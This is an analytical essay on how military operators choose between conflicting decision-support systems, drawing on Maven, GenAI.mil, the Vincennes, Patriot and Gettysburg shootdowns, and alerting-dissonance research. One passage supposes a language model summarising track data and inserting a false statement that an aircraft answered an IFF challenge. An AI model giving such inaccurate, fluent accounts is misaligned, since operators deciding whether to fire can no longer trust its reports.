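# Joint-command AI doctrine and operators' default trust when systems disagree

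## Joint commands, separate systems and default trust

A joint command is a headquarters or force in which two or more services of one country, such as its army and navy, work under a single commander. A coalition command also includes forces of other countries. Each service brings its own computer systems, many of which do not exchange data automatically. When two systems give conflicting information about the same aircraft, target or plan, someone on the staff has to choose between them, often quickly. Doctrine, the official principles and procedures that guide forces, can narrow the choice, but people use judgment in applying it, and problems arise from that judgment.

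Suppose a joint command is defending a port, and an Army captain on its staff is watching two screens. The Army system marks an approaching aircraft hostile. The aircraft is descending toward the port, matches no flight on the day's schedule, and has not answered an electronic challenge. The Navy system, which displays data from a ship offshore, marks the same aircraft friendly because the ship received a valid answer to its own challenge nine minutes ago. The captain has worked with the Army system for six years and had two days of instruction on the Navy one. The aircraft will be close enough to release a weapon in about a minute, and before then she must advise the commander whether to fire.

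Both screens show a track, which is a system's running record of one detected object's position, course and assigned identity. Radar supplies the position and course. Software or a person infers the identity, which can stay on the screen after the evidence for it is out of date. The electronic challenge is identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that sends a coded signal to an aircraft. A valid reply marks the aircraft as friendly, but the lack of a reply doesn't prove it is hostile, because its equipment may have failed, its crew may have loaded the wrong codes, or it may be an airliner, which has no military codes.

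The two systems are decision-support systems, software that identifies, ranks or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Such software may or may not use machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. The captain is the operator, which here means anyone who reads a system's output and acts on it or uses it to advise a commander.

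### Why the systems are separate

Under US law, the services recruit, train and equip forces, and joint commands direct those forces in the field. Central Command, for example, runs US operations in the Middle East. A joint commander therefore receives people and equipment that the services chose. The Army buys air-defence systems to protect troops and bases, the Navy buys them to protect ships, and each service trains its own people on its own equipment. This makes sense for each service alone, but it makes things harder for the captain at the port.

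The services also developed their first AI tools separately. The Air Force Research Laboratory built its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, and BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* lists CamoGPT and AskSage among the other military products of that period. Some of this separation is now ending. Collins (2026) reports in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that the Department of the Air Force is phasing out NIPRGPT in favour of a common platform. But the Army is testing its own Next Generation Command and Control system, and a new Navy strategy calls for language models that run aboard ships and keep working when an enemy jams communications, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. While its link is jammed, a ship has only the data it last received, and its model is a non-integrated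 system even if it was designed to be integrated.

Integration would automate a job that the captain otherwise does by eye and by voice. The software would first convert both reports to the same coordinates and the same time, since an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second moves 2.5 kilometres in ten seconds. It would then test whether the two tracks belong to the same aircraft. If they do, it would set the two identities side by side with the evidence for each and the age of that evidence, apply a rule or raise an alert, and send the result to every screen. Without integration, the captain has a minute to read two positions, guess the delay between them, and call the ship to ask how and when its crew identified the aircraft as friendly.

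Link 16 is a military data link that ships, aircraft and ground units use to exchange tracks and their own positions, so a friendly aircraft on the link reports itself. The link helps only connected units, though, and two systems that receive the same track can still give it different identities.

### Default trust, two biases and calibrated reliance

Default trust means following one source without checking whether it is the better one in that case. If the captain sees "hostile" on the Army screen and advises the commander to fire, without asking what the Navy's label is based on, she has shown default trust. This is true even if the aircraft turns out to be an enemy, because the term describes how she chose, not whether she was right.

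Automation bias and algorithm aversion differ from default trust because both compare what an operator does with how accurate the source is. Automation bias is relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's output even though it is more accurate than the alternative. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compares West Point cadets with the general public, separates automation bias into errors of commission, in which the user acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which the user fails to act because no alert came. Firing on a friendly aircraft because of the Army's label would be an error of commission. If an enemy aircraft had instead been given the Navy's friendly label, no alarm would have sounded, and a staff that waited for one would have made an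 error of omission.

Diagnosing either bias requires a figure for accuracy. Suppose the two systems disagreed in this way 100 times in past exercises, and the Navy's "friendly" label was right 80 times. If the captain follows the Army screen because she has always taken its warnings seriously, she relies on it more than its record warrants, which is automation bias. If the Navy's label comes from a machine-learning classifier with the same record, she shows algorithm aversion by dismissing it as a computer's guess and relying on her own reading of the flight path, which also points to "hostile" but is less accurate. If the Army's label had been right 80 times instead, following the Army screen would be neither bias.

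In all three versions, she gives the commander the same advice, and it agrees with the Army system, which she has trained on and used most. An observer who knew only that she had sided with that system could not tell which version had taken place. So a finding that operators favour the familiar system does not by itself show that they choose badly.

Researchers usually define the two biases for one person who either takes one machine's advice or decides for herself. With two machines, rejecting one output often means accepting another, so a single choice can count as both too much reliance on the Army's software and too little on the Navy's. The captain may also reject the Navy's label because it is the Navy's, without having any opinion about algorithms. An experiment that compares a human adviser with a computer would not detect that motive.

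Calibrated reliance is following a source when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. The captain, for example, could accept the Navy's label if the ship has tracked the aircraft continuously since the IFF reply, and trust it much less if the ship lost the aircraft for a while and then picked up something nearby. She would still make mistakes, because even a perfectly calibrated operator will be wrong 20% of the time if her only information comes from a source that is right 80% of the time.

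### Where AI now enters: Maven

The Maven Smart System is the most prominent AI decision-support system in US targeting. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for objects of interest, and the software company Palantir later turned it into a much larger command-and-control platform. It draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Image-recognition software draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component proposes a weapon for each target. Users can also ask Maven questions in ordinary language. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's model Claude supplied that function and the Pentagon was considering Google,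 xAI and OpenAI as replacements.

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Users are still taught separately despite this growth. In October the Marine Corps, whose previous licence covered only some of its commands, opened Maven to all of them on one secret network. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) adds that the Corps is encouraging each command to appoint its own lead for introducing the system. A Marine and a soldier may therefore use the same software with quite different preparation.

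Harper reports that officials credit Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That averages about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Many people worked in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each target. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, as saying that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small", which leaves little time to compare sources.

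Maven is also an attempt at integration. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credits it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems, as Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Fewer systems should mean fewer conflicts for the operator to resolve, but some conflicts may only be hidden. If software combines a fresh drone image with an old database entry into a single recommendation, the operator sees only that recommendation and has no second screen to compare it with. Feldstein makes the related point that a design flaw can have outsized effects because software does so much of the combining.

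A strike on the first day of the war hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to O'Connor, press reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had still not released its inquiry in late November 2026. Until investigators publish what the operators saw, the case cannot show whom or what they trusted. There is also little public evidence of Maven's accuracy. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in the war, according to Newsmax, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm in Somalia. Without an accuracy record, outsiders cannot judge whether Maven's users trust it too much or too little.

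### General-purpose models on GenAI.mil

Staffs also use general-purpose language models, mostly through GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, joined on 31 August 2026. Vincent reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) that officials had planned to add Claude too, until Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. All three models on the platform are cleared for sensitive but unclassified work, including planning and logistics. The Pentagon intends to extend such models to its secret and top-secret networks.

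The number of people who use the platform is less certain than the headlines suggest. The Decoder and Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, both gave 1.5 million daily users in June 2026. The word "daily" is probably a mistake, because Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, gave the same number that month simply as users, and it falls between the totals of 1.2 million individual users in April and 1.7 million in September. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, Harper (2026) reported that a Pentagon official told a conference that about half a million of those 1.7 million used generative AI "pretty much every day". According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, Stanley spoke a day later of up to 2 million people a week, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 1.7 million.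 Half a million is the best available figure for near-daily use.

Two staffs on this platform can easily get different answers to the same question. Suppose an Army staff and a Navy staff both ask how many days of fuel a port can supply. One uses Gemini and the other ChatGPT, which different companies trained on different material. Even the same model can give two different answers, because it usually picks each word fragment by a weighted random draw. Settings can also change the answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that Grok offers "auto", "fast" and "expert" levels of reasoning. The staffs may also have uploaded different files, one of them a year old.

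Custom tools widen the gap. Personnel have used GenAI.mil to create about 100,000 agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a series of steps, and a Pentagon task force works with individual units to build more. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes one such agent, made with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. An agent fitted so closely to one unit's habits may contain assumptions that the neighbouring staff has never seen. Two officers can each cite "GenAI.mil" in good faith even though the agents that produced their answers have almost nothing in common.

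### What machine learning changes

The best-documented accidents in this field, the shootdowns of 1988, 2003 and 2024, involved rule-based automation, in which engineers had written the conditions for classifying an object or raising an alarm. Investigators who have the recorded data can replay it through such a system and find the rule that produced the output. A machine-learning system's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training rather than on written rules. Investigators can change the inputs and see how the output changes, but they may never find a plain reason for a particular error.

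The errors also look different. Kahn and colleagues observe that AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures that would warn the user. They add that little behavioural research has been done on automation bias in military settings, so much of the evidence on how operators respond still comes from older automation and from civilians. That evidence probably applies best where the human task is the same, as when two labels conflict and time is short. It is a weaker guide to how operators respond to fluent text. On the captain's Army screen, the missing IFF reply at least shows as a gap. A language model's summary of the same data could include a false statement that the aircraft had replied, which would read just like the true statements around it.

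## What operators believed in the shootdowns of 1988, 2003 and 2024

In 1988 a US cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003 US Army missile batteries shot down two friendly jets over Iraq, and in 2024 another US cruiser shot down a fighter from the aircraft carrier it was protecting. The operators did not always follow the system they knew best. Official inquiries followed all three incidents, so we can examine what information the operators had and what they believed.

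### USS Vincennes, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. During the fight, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. About seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected the plane, the captain, William Rogers, turned the firing key, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board. The Vincennes was one of the first ships with Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles.

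Later writers disagree about what Aegis showed. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off and that the crew failed to recognise this. In other accounts, Aegis mistook the airliner for a fighter and the crew believed it. The official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), fully supports neither version.

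Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, had specialists go through the ship's data tapes second by second. The tapes recorded an aircraft that climbed steadily from take-off, inside its assigned airway, until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. It answered IFF challenges in Mode III, which airliners use, though military aircraft can use it too. So the sensors were right, but Aegis had no means of identifying the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the findings that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Sailors made that judgment, and they decided that this one was an Iranian F-14 fighter.

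The F-14 label came from an IFF console, whose operator received a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. The console takes replies from a chosen band of distance, which the operator must move by hand to follow a target. He had set the band over Bandar Abbas, and it probably stayed on the airfield there as the airliner flew towards the ship. A military aircraft on the ground may have sent the reply. The ship's main radar system never picked up a Mode II reply, but when the operator announced an F-14, only one officer raised the possibility of an airliner.

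A second error followed a few minutes later. The tactical information coordinator, a sailor who passed reports to the senior officers over an internal voice circuit, began announcing that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. His own console would have shown the altitude rising. The captain's air-warfare adviser had the same read-out in front of him but did not check it before telling Rogers as fact that the aircraft was diving at the ship. The adviser later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning shipmates he had worked with and thought reliable. Rogers routinely relied on his operators instead of reading the console because they had more training on it than he did. The large screens he was watching could not display altitude as it changed.

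This was default trust, but the officers were trusting a person. The usual labels for bias do not fit the crew very well, because the crew gave far too much weight to one reply on an IFF console and almost none to a correct altitude read-out. A psychiatrist and a physiologist whom Fogarty called in suggested that someone under heavy stress who is already convinced of a story may reject information that does not fit it, which would explain both errors. The crew had reasons to be convinced. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend, Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and the aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings.

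Rogers took some contrary evidence into account. He told his superiors that he intended to fire at 20 miles and received permission, but he held off because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the supposed fighter. By the time it was within ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide.

The two senior officers who endorsed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it was decisive, because only 20 to 30 seconds separated the first report of a descent from the decision to fire, and the aircraft was closing on the ship either way. He also argued that without the F-14 label the crew would have kept the earlier one, "unidentified assumed hostile", and acted no differently. That earlier label was based on directives from the region's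 joint task force, which required ships to treat all tracks that began in Iran as assumed enemies. Crist ordered a correction. If Crowe was right, better reading of the consoles might not have saved the airliner, because written guidance had already inclined the crew to treat it as hostile.

Cox (2018), who directed the Navy's history office, describes another cause in *The Fog of War*. Ships that share data number their tracks so that everyone can refer to the same aircraft. According to Cox, Rogers asked for an update on track 4474, the number he had for the airliner. By then the computers had matched the airliner to a track held by a nearby frigate, USS Sides, and adopted that ship's number, 4131. They had given 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. The reply Rogers received, "descending", described the jet rather than the airliner.

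The inquiry's executive summary and endorsements do not mention this episode. According to the summary, the ship assigned number 4131 within seconds of first detection, and Crist attributed the false altitude to the coordinator's state of mind. Crowe, however, conceded that the investigators had not reconciled the reports of a descent with the recorded data. A reused number would explain part of that discrepancy, since it could have made one honest answer wrong. It explains less well why the coordinator kept reporting a descent as the range fell from eleven miles to nine while his own console showed a climb. The reused number is a plausible contributing cause, which the official summary neither confirms nor rules out.

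Events on Sides bear more directly on the question of familiar systems. Her captain, David Carlson, saw on his own radar an aircraft climbing gradually, with none of the emissions of an F-14. He pointed his missile radar at it, which should have made a military pilot react, but the aircraft did not respond. He correctly concluded from the equipment he knew that it was an airliner. Cox reports that Carlson did not transmit this because he assumed that the Aegis cruiser, with its more advanced system, had a better picture than he did. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* cites unnamed officials who said that the frigate Montgomery's radar had also shown the airliner level or rising.

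Checking the altitude read-out would have shown that the aircraft was not descending, and a call from Sides would have given Rogers a second opinion. The remedies mostly addressed the mistaken belief that the aircraft was descending. Crowe suggested showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens and having a senior officer confirm any report that changes the situation just before firing. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* adds that the defence secretary promised psychological testing for Aegis operators.

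Some of the later confusion about the case dates from its first days, when Crowe told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its normal corridor. Fogarty's findings contradicted both claims, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* explained when his report appeared.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. In two other incidents, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

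In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. According to Kahn and colleagues, it found that the shootdowns came from a chain of human and machine failures. The Board thought that Patriot's displays, software and operating philosophy did not suit the mission. The Army preferred to run the system automatically because that was faster, and its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default. In that mode Patriot identifies a threat and fires at it unless a person intervenes. This preference makes sense against ballistic missiles, which leave an operator very little time, but it made much less sense over Iraq in 2003, where nearly everything in the air was friendly.

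Automatic mode cannot fully explain the incidents, because in some of them the battery was in semi-automatic mode, in which the software picks out and ranks threats but a person must order the launch. In those cases, a person ordered the launch against a track the system had misidentified. Critics blamed the training, which consisted largely of rote drills and gave operators little practice in judging whether an identification was sound. Crews had learned to react quickly and engage early, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave them further reason not to question the system.

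The conflicting sources are harder to identify here than in the Vincennes case. The Patriot software marked the aircraft as threats. The day's flight plans and the people controlling the flights could have contradicted it, but the Board also found that Patriot had poor links to other systems, so much of that evidence may never have reached the operators. They did trust the screen too readily, but in that case they also had little to check it against. A more sceptical operator would still have needed someone to call, and a link that carried friendly tracks into the battery's control van might have exposed the error even if operators had trusted the screen just as much.

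### Whether the Army trusts the system and the Navy trusts the crew

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to argue that an organisation can bias its operators. The two systems have much the same functions, from manual identification to automatic firing. On their account, the Army encouraged operators to rely on the system by making automatic operation the default and rewarding speed in drills, while the Navy relied more on the crew's judgement. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft even when the software could do it, and Navy training material warns that parts of Aegis are prone to fail.

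The written guidance is better evidence for this contrast than the accidents are. An instruction to fight in automatic mode directly shows what the Army wanted from its operators. The evidence for the Navy is weaker. The training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes fired, so it cannot show what Rogers's crew had learned and may even reflect lessons from the shootdown. The manual is also mixed evidence, because it says that the IFF equipment may well be faulty but that a crew short of time must assume a contact without a correct reply is an enemy.

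One accident from each service is very little evidence that the services differ. If the two services were identical, and half of all serious errors in each came from trusting the system too much and half from trusting it too little, one accident picked at random from each would still show too much trust in the Army and too little in the Navy a quarter of the time. Counting the second Patriot shootdown separately adds less evidence than it might seem to, because both batteries had the same software, doctrine and training.

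The accidents also differed in ways other than the service involved. Rogers was fighting a surface battle while his crew assessed the aircraft, and the cases are fifteen years apart. The Vincennes is also an imperfect example of distrust in machines, because the F-14 label came from a console reading.

A proper test would include engagements in which nothing went wrong, and would count how often crews in each service overrode their system and how often they were right to, in similar traffic and with equipment of similar accuracy. Accident reports cannot provide those numbers. Kahn and colleagues conclude only that neither approach guarantees safety. A month after they published in November 2024, a Navy crew made an error that looked more like the Army's.

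### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the strike group of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which was in the Red Sea fighting Yemen's Houthi movement. On the night of 21–22 December the group struck Houthi targets, and the Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. Later that night the cruiser mistook two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at them. The first missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. According to Air Force Times, the cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

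The Navy published its investigation a year later, with many of the conclusions blacked out. The official summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little training as a group, a lack of cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and insisting, when a colleague is about to make a mistake. The summary does not mention faulty equipment, which press accounts of the 152-page investigation discuss at length.

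TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists the IFF faults that watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the consoles, described to investigators. Old IFF returns lingered on the display, and returns in Mode 5, an encrypted military mode, sometimes failed to appear. IFF also did not always correlate with the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines radar measurements from ships and aircraft into a shared picture. That last fault could be especially misleading. Even if a friendly jet answered the ship's challenge correctly and the ship had a good radar track of it, the system might not attach the answer to the track. The jet would then look much like a missile on the screen, because missiles never reply.

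Link 16 should have provided a separate check, but it had been unreliable for weeks. That night it went down at about 6 p.m. Greenwich time and came back just after 9. The cruiser fired more than two hours later, at 11:25 and 11:26, but investigators still listed the ship's deficiencies as including a fault in the position reports that friendly aircraft send over the link. A crew that had seen the link come back could easily have assumed that every friendly jet was on it again.

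The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

The crew could not work around the broken IFF system because it did not know the system was broken. People on the ship had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were on their way back, and that the new operators were unaware of the malfunction. Business Insider, which saw the investigation before its release, reports that the Navy had found a wider problem early in the deployment, a "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system that affected identification and mutual tracking, among other functions.

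The operators on watch did not know that IFF was broken, so they reasoned as though it worked. They could reasonably have had some suspicion of an aircraft that gave no friendly reply if IFF had been working, but with it broken, the missing reply carried almost no information. The investigators, quoted in Air Force Times, described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly.

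Poor planning made the mistake more likely. Gettysburg's crew had not taken part in planning the night's strikes, and not every unit had received the air wing's air defence plan. When commands reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group against the Houthi response, the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised and called his superiors to raise concerns. Observers on the ship also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, so an unknown contact approaching the carrier would almost certainly have seemed to them to be a threat.

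The cruiser's display marked the two jets as unknown, which conflicted with nearly everything the carrier's people knew about their own aircraft. The Washington Times quotes the investigators as saying that "multiple data points" should have indicated friendly aircraft. At 11:25 that night, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Then a voice said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), the investigators concluded that watchstanders across the group had the information and time to prevent the incident.

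The two launches were only about a minute apart, so a warning prompted by the first missile had to get through almost at once to stop the second. The investigators thought the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second launch. The battle watch captain, the officer supervising the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report, and the crew either ignored or did not hear others' calls to cease fire. Most of those five minutes came after the second launch. An order to cease fire could not have saved the first jet, but the delay could have been fatal for the third.

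The crew had two earlier chances to save the first jet, and neither required new equipment. If the outgoing watch had mentioned the IFF fault, the new operators would have known how little a missing reply meant. A call to the carrier to ask which of its jets were still in the air would have corrected the belief that all of them had landed.

The Navy says such exchanges failed because the ships' crews barely knew how the other ships operated. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and had joined the other ships in the Red Sea only on 18 December. One strike group official told the investigators that the group's two-day joint sail had been too short to learn from what went wrong. Staff had simply worked through a list of exercises.

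The published accounts describe a watch that was unaware of any disagreement between systems, so these figures don't show that the crew preferred its own system because it knew that system best. The crew lacked experience of working with the rest of the group, which could make people slower to ask a question or to recognise an odd silence, whichever display they trusted. The seven days are good evidence that preparation was poor, but they reveal little about which system the crew preferred.

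The investigators judged Hodges's decision to fire wrong given all the information available to him, but accepted that earlier decisions, some of them outside his control, had limited his options. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the cumulative risk from faulty equipment and an underprepared group.

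The corrective measures address both causes. Officials told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident, and that the IFF interoperability problem also affected other ships. They also announced 15 combat training initiatives, and the officer who oversaw the investigation recommended sending the report to dozens of units. TWZ reports no results from these measures. The spending shows that the Navy took the software seriously, but a crew that can spot this fault may still miss the next one. The only way to find out would be to quietly disable IFF during an exercise and time how long the watch takes to notice.

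The Gettysburg case is also evidence against a simple contrast between the services. Kahn and colleagues write that Navy crews learn that their equipment may fail and that the judgment is theirs, yet this crew erred by believing that its equipment worked.

### Joint, coalition and single-service cases

The Gettysburg case involved only one service, since the cruiser, the carrier and the jets all belonged to the Navy. The crews in the Vincennes case were also all Navy, although their ships answered to a joint task force whose directives shaped the first label. In 2003, the shootdown of a Navy F/A-18 by an Army battery was a joint case, and the shootdown of a British Tornado was a coalition case. These two incidents are the closest to a joint command's problem, but they also have the thinnest accounts of what the operators saw. The Navy cases show that people can misread each other's data even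 when they share doctrine and use similar equipment. Operators from different services start with less in common, but so few accidents cannot show how much that adds to the risk.

The United States also lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026, during the war with Iran. If allied fire brought them down, this was a coalition case, but only an official account of what the firing crew saw and believed would show anything about operators' trust.

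The accidents of 1988, 2003 and 2024 cannot show whether operators would trust an AI classifier more or less than a rule-based system, but the Gettysburg fault could mislead either one. If the system relied on IFF replies, it could label a friendly jet hostile because the replies never reached the jet's track, and an operator who did not know about the fault would have no reason to doubt the label.

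These cases also do not prove that familiarity caused the error. To show that, investigators would need evidence that operators saw both outputs, followed the worse one because they had trained on it, and would have chosen differently if they had trained on the other. The closest they have is the Vincennes adviser's statement that he had no reason to doubt the men reporting to him. But he was explaining why he trusted his shipmates, and the console he failed to check was part of his own ship's system.

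## Finding out why two systems disagree

Before the captain at the port chooses between "hostile" and "friendly", she needs to know why the two systems disagree. If the Navy's label belongs to a different aircraft, it is no evidence about this one. If it belongs to the right aircraft but is nine minutes old, it is still some evidence, and a fresh IFF challenge might resolve the disagreement. If the two services use the word "hostile" differently, both screens may be correct. She can find out which of these is true without deciding which system she trusts more.

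### Five causes of disagreement

Two outputs may conflict because they describe different objects. According to Cox, this happened on the Vincennes when the captain asked about a track number that the computers had reassigned to a descending Navy jet. An operator can look for this by comparing both tracks at the same moment for a mismatch in position, height or course. The direction of a gap in position also helps distinguish a reporting delay from other causes. A delay leaves a track behind the real aircraft along its flight path, so a track five kilometres behind a jet flying at 250 metres per second fits a delay of 20 seconds. If the jet has flown straight, a delay cannot put its track five kilometres to one side, so that gap suggests two aircraft or a slightly misaligned sensor.

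One of the outputs may be out of date. The Navy's label at the port is based on a nine-minute-old reply, and an aircraft at that speed covers 135 kilometres in nine minutes. The ship's radar may have updated the position a second ago, so the operator has to ask how old the identity evidence is, as well as the track. If someone repeats the identity check and the conflict disappears, the old evidence was probably the cause.

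A fault in one system usually affects more than one object. On Gettysburg, IFF replies did not always reach the right track, which could have happened with any friendly jet. An operator can look for a fault by checking how the system labels an aircraft whose identity is known. If that label is wrong, the system's label for the unknown aircraft deserves little weight.

Alerts that arrive in the wrong order are another sign of a fault. Kuchar (1998), in *White Paper on Multiple Independent Alerting Systems*, gives the example of airliners with two independent terrain-warning systems. Engineers designed the newer one to alert first, and pilots learn to expect that. An error in the newer system's terrain database could make the older one alert first. Kuchar worries that the pilot may then not fully trust the older system, even though its warning is correct.

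Systems also disagree because they use different categories or thresholds. In *A Probability-Based Alerting Logic for Aircraft on Parallel Approach*, Carpenter and Kuchar (1997) developed a warning that sounds when the probability of a collision exceeds an acceptable level. Someone has to choose that level, so two systems can both calculate a probability of 30% and still disagree about whether to sound the alarm, if one alerts at 20% and the other at 40%. Labels can also depend on orders. The Vincennes crew labelled the airliner "unidentified assumed hostile" because of regional directives, and a ship under other orders might have called the same track "unknown". Investigators can recognise this kind of disagreement when the systems' measurements match but their labels or alerts differ.

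Finally, two systems can infer different things from the same data. AVweb's *Inside Conflict Alert* describes two detectors in air traffic control software. One projects the paths of two aircraft and, away from airports, typically compares their future separation with limits of 1.2 nautical miles and 400 feet. The other is a backup that uses their present positions, because the projection can miss aircraft that have just turned or changed their rate of climb. The two detectors could still disagree if they used the same limits. An operator can suspect this kind of disagreement when two systems have the same inputs and definitions but give different answers, especially just after an aircraft manoeuvres.

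The causes can combine. If the ship lost track of the aircraft and then started tracking another one nearby, the Navy's label is both old and attached to the wrong object.

### Song and Kuchar's model of dissonance

Lixia Song and James Kuchar, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a formal way to find such conflicts before they happen. They call the problem dissonance. In her 2002 thesis, *Modeling, analyzing, and mitigating dissonance between alerting systems*, Song uses the term for information from different alerting systems that suggests different threat levels, different actions, or both.

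In the model, the state of a situation is the set of quantities that matter at one moment, such as an aircraft's distance and speed. Every possible state is a point on a map. Each system's threshold is a line across the map, and the system alerts only when the state is on one side of that line. Two systems with one threshold each can therefore divide the map into four regions, where neither alerts, only the first alerts, only the second alerts, or both alert. Kuchar's white paper contains a simple version in which one system measures time to impact and the other measures distance.

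Suppose the port has two such systems, both working perfectly. The Army's system alerts when an aircraft is less than 60 seconds away, and the Navy's alerts when it is less than 10 kilometres away.

| Approaching aircraft | Army alert starts at | Navy alert starts at | Period with only one alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet, 250 metres per second | 15 km | 10 km | 20 seconds, Army only |
| Drone, 50 metres per second | 3 km | 10 km | 140 seconds, Navy only |

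Only an aircraft flying at about 167 metres per second, or 600 kilometres per hour, would set off both alerts at once. At any other speed the systems disagree for a while, and that disagreement alone requires no action. An operator who knows the thresholds can test this explanation. With the jet at 12 kilometres, the Navy alert should follow in eight seconds. If it does not, something other than the thresholds is causing the disagreement. Kuchar likewise argues that when one system alerts and the other does not, the operator needs some basis for deciding which to believe, and that training in how each system works can provide it.

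In *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. I. Modeling and analysis*, Song and Kuchar (2003) trace dissonance to two main causes, differences in logic and sensor error. For differences in logic, the only cause in the port example so far, they calculate the conditions under which the systems will disagree. For sensor error, they estimate the probability of disagreement. Suppose the Navy's distance readings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 500 metres. With the jet at 9.5 kilometres, both systems should alert, but about 16% of the Navy's readings will put it beyond 10 kilometres and produce no alert. With the jet at 10.5 kilometres, about 16% of readings will set off the Navy alert too early, and the two systems will agree because of an error.

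Different thresholds and different inferences are both differences in logic, while many faults appear as sensor error. Operators need the finer five-way division because the remedies differ. They also have to consider whether the outputs describe the same object. Kuchar's white paper deals with systems that watch for the same hazard, but two services may have labeled two different aircraft.

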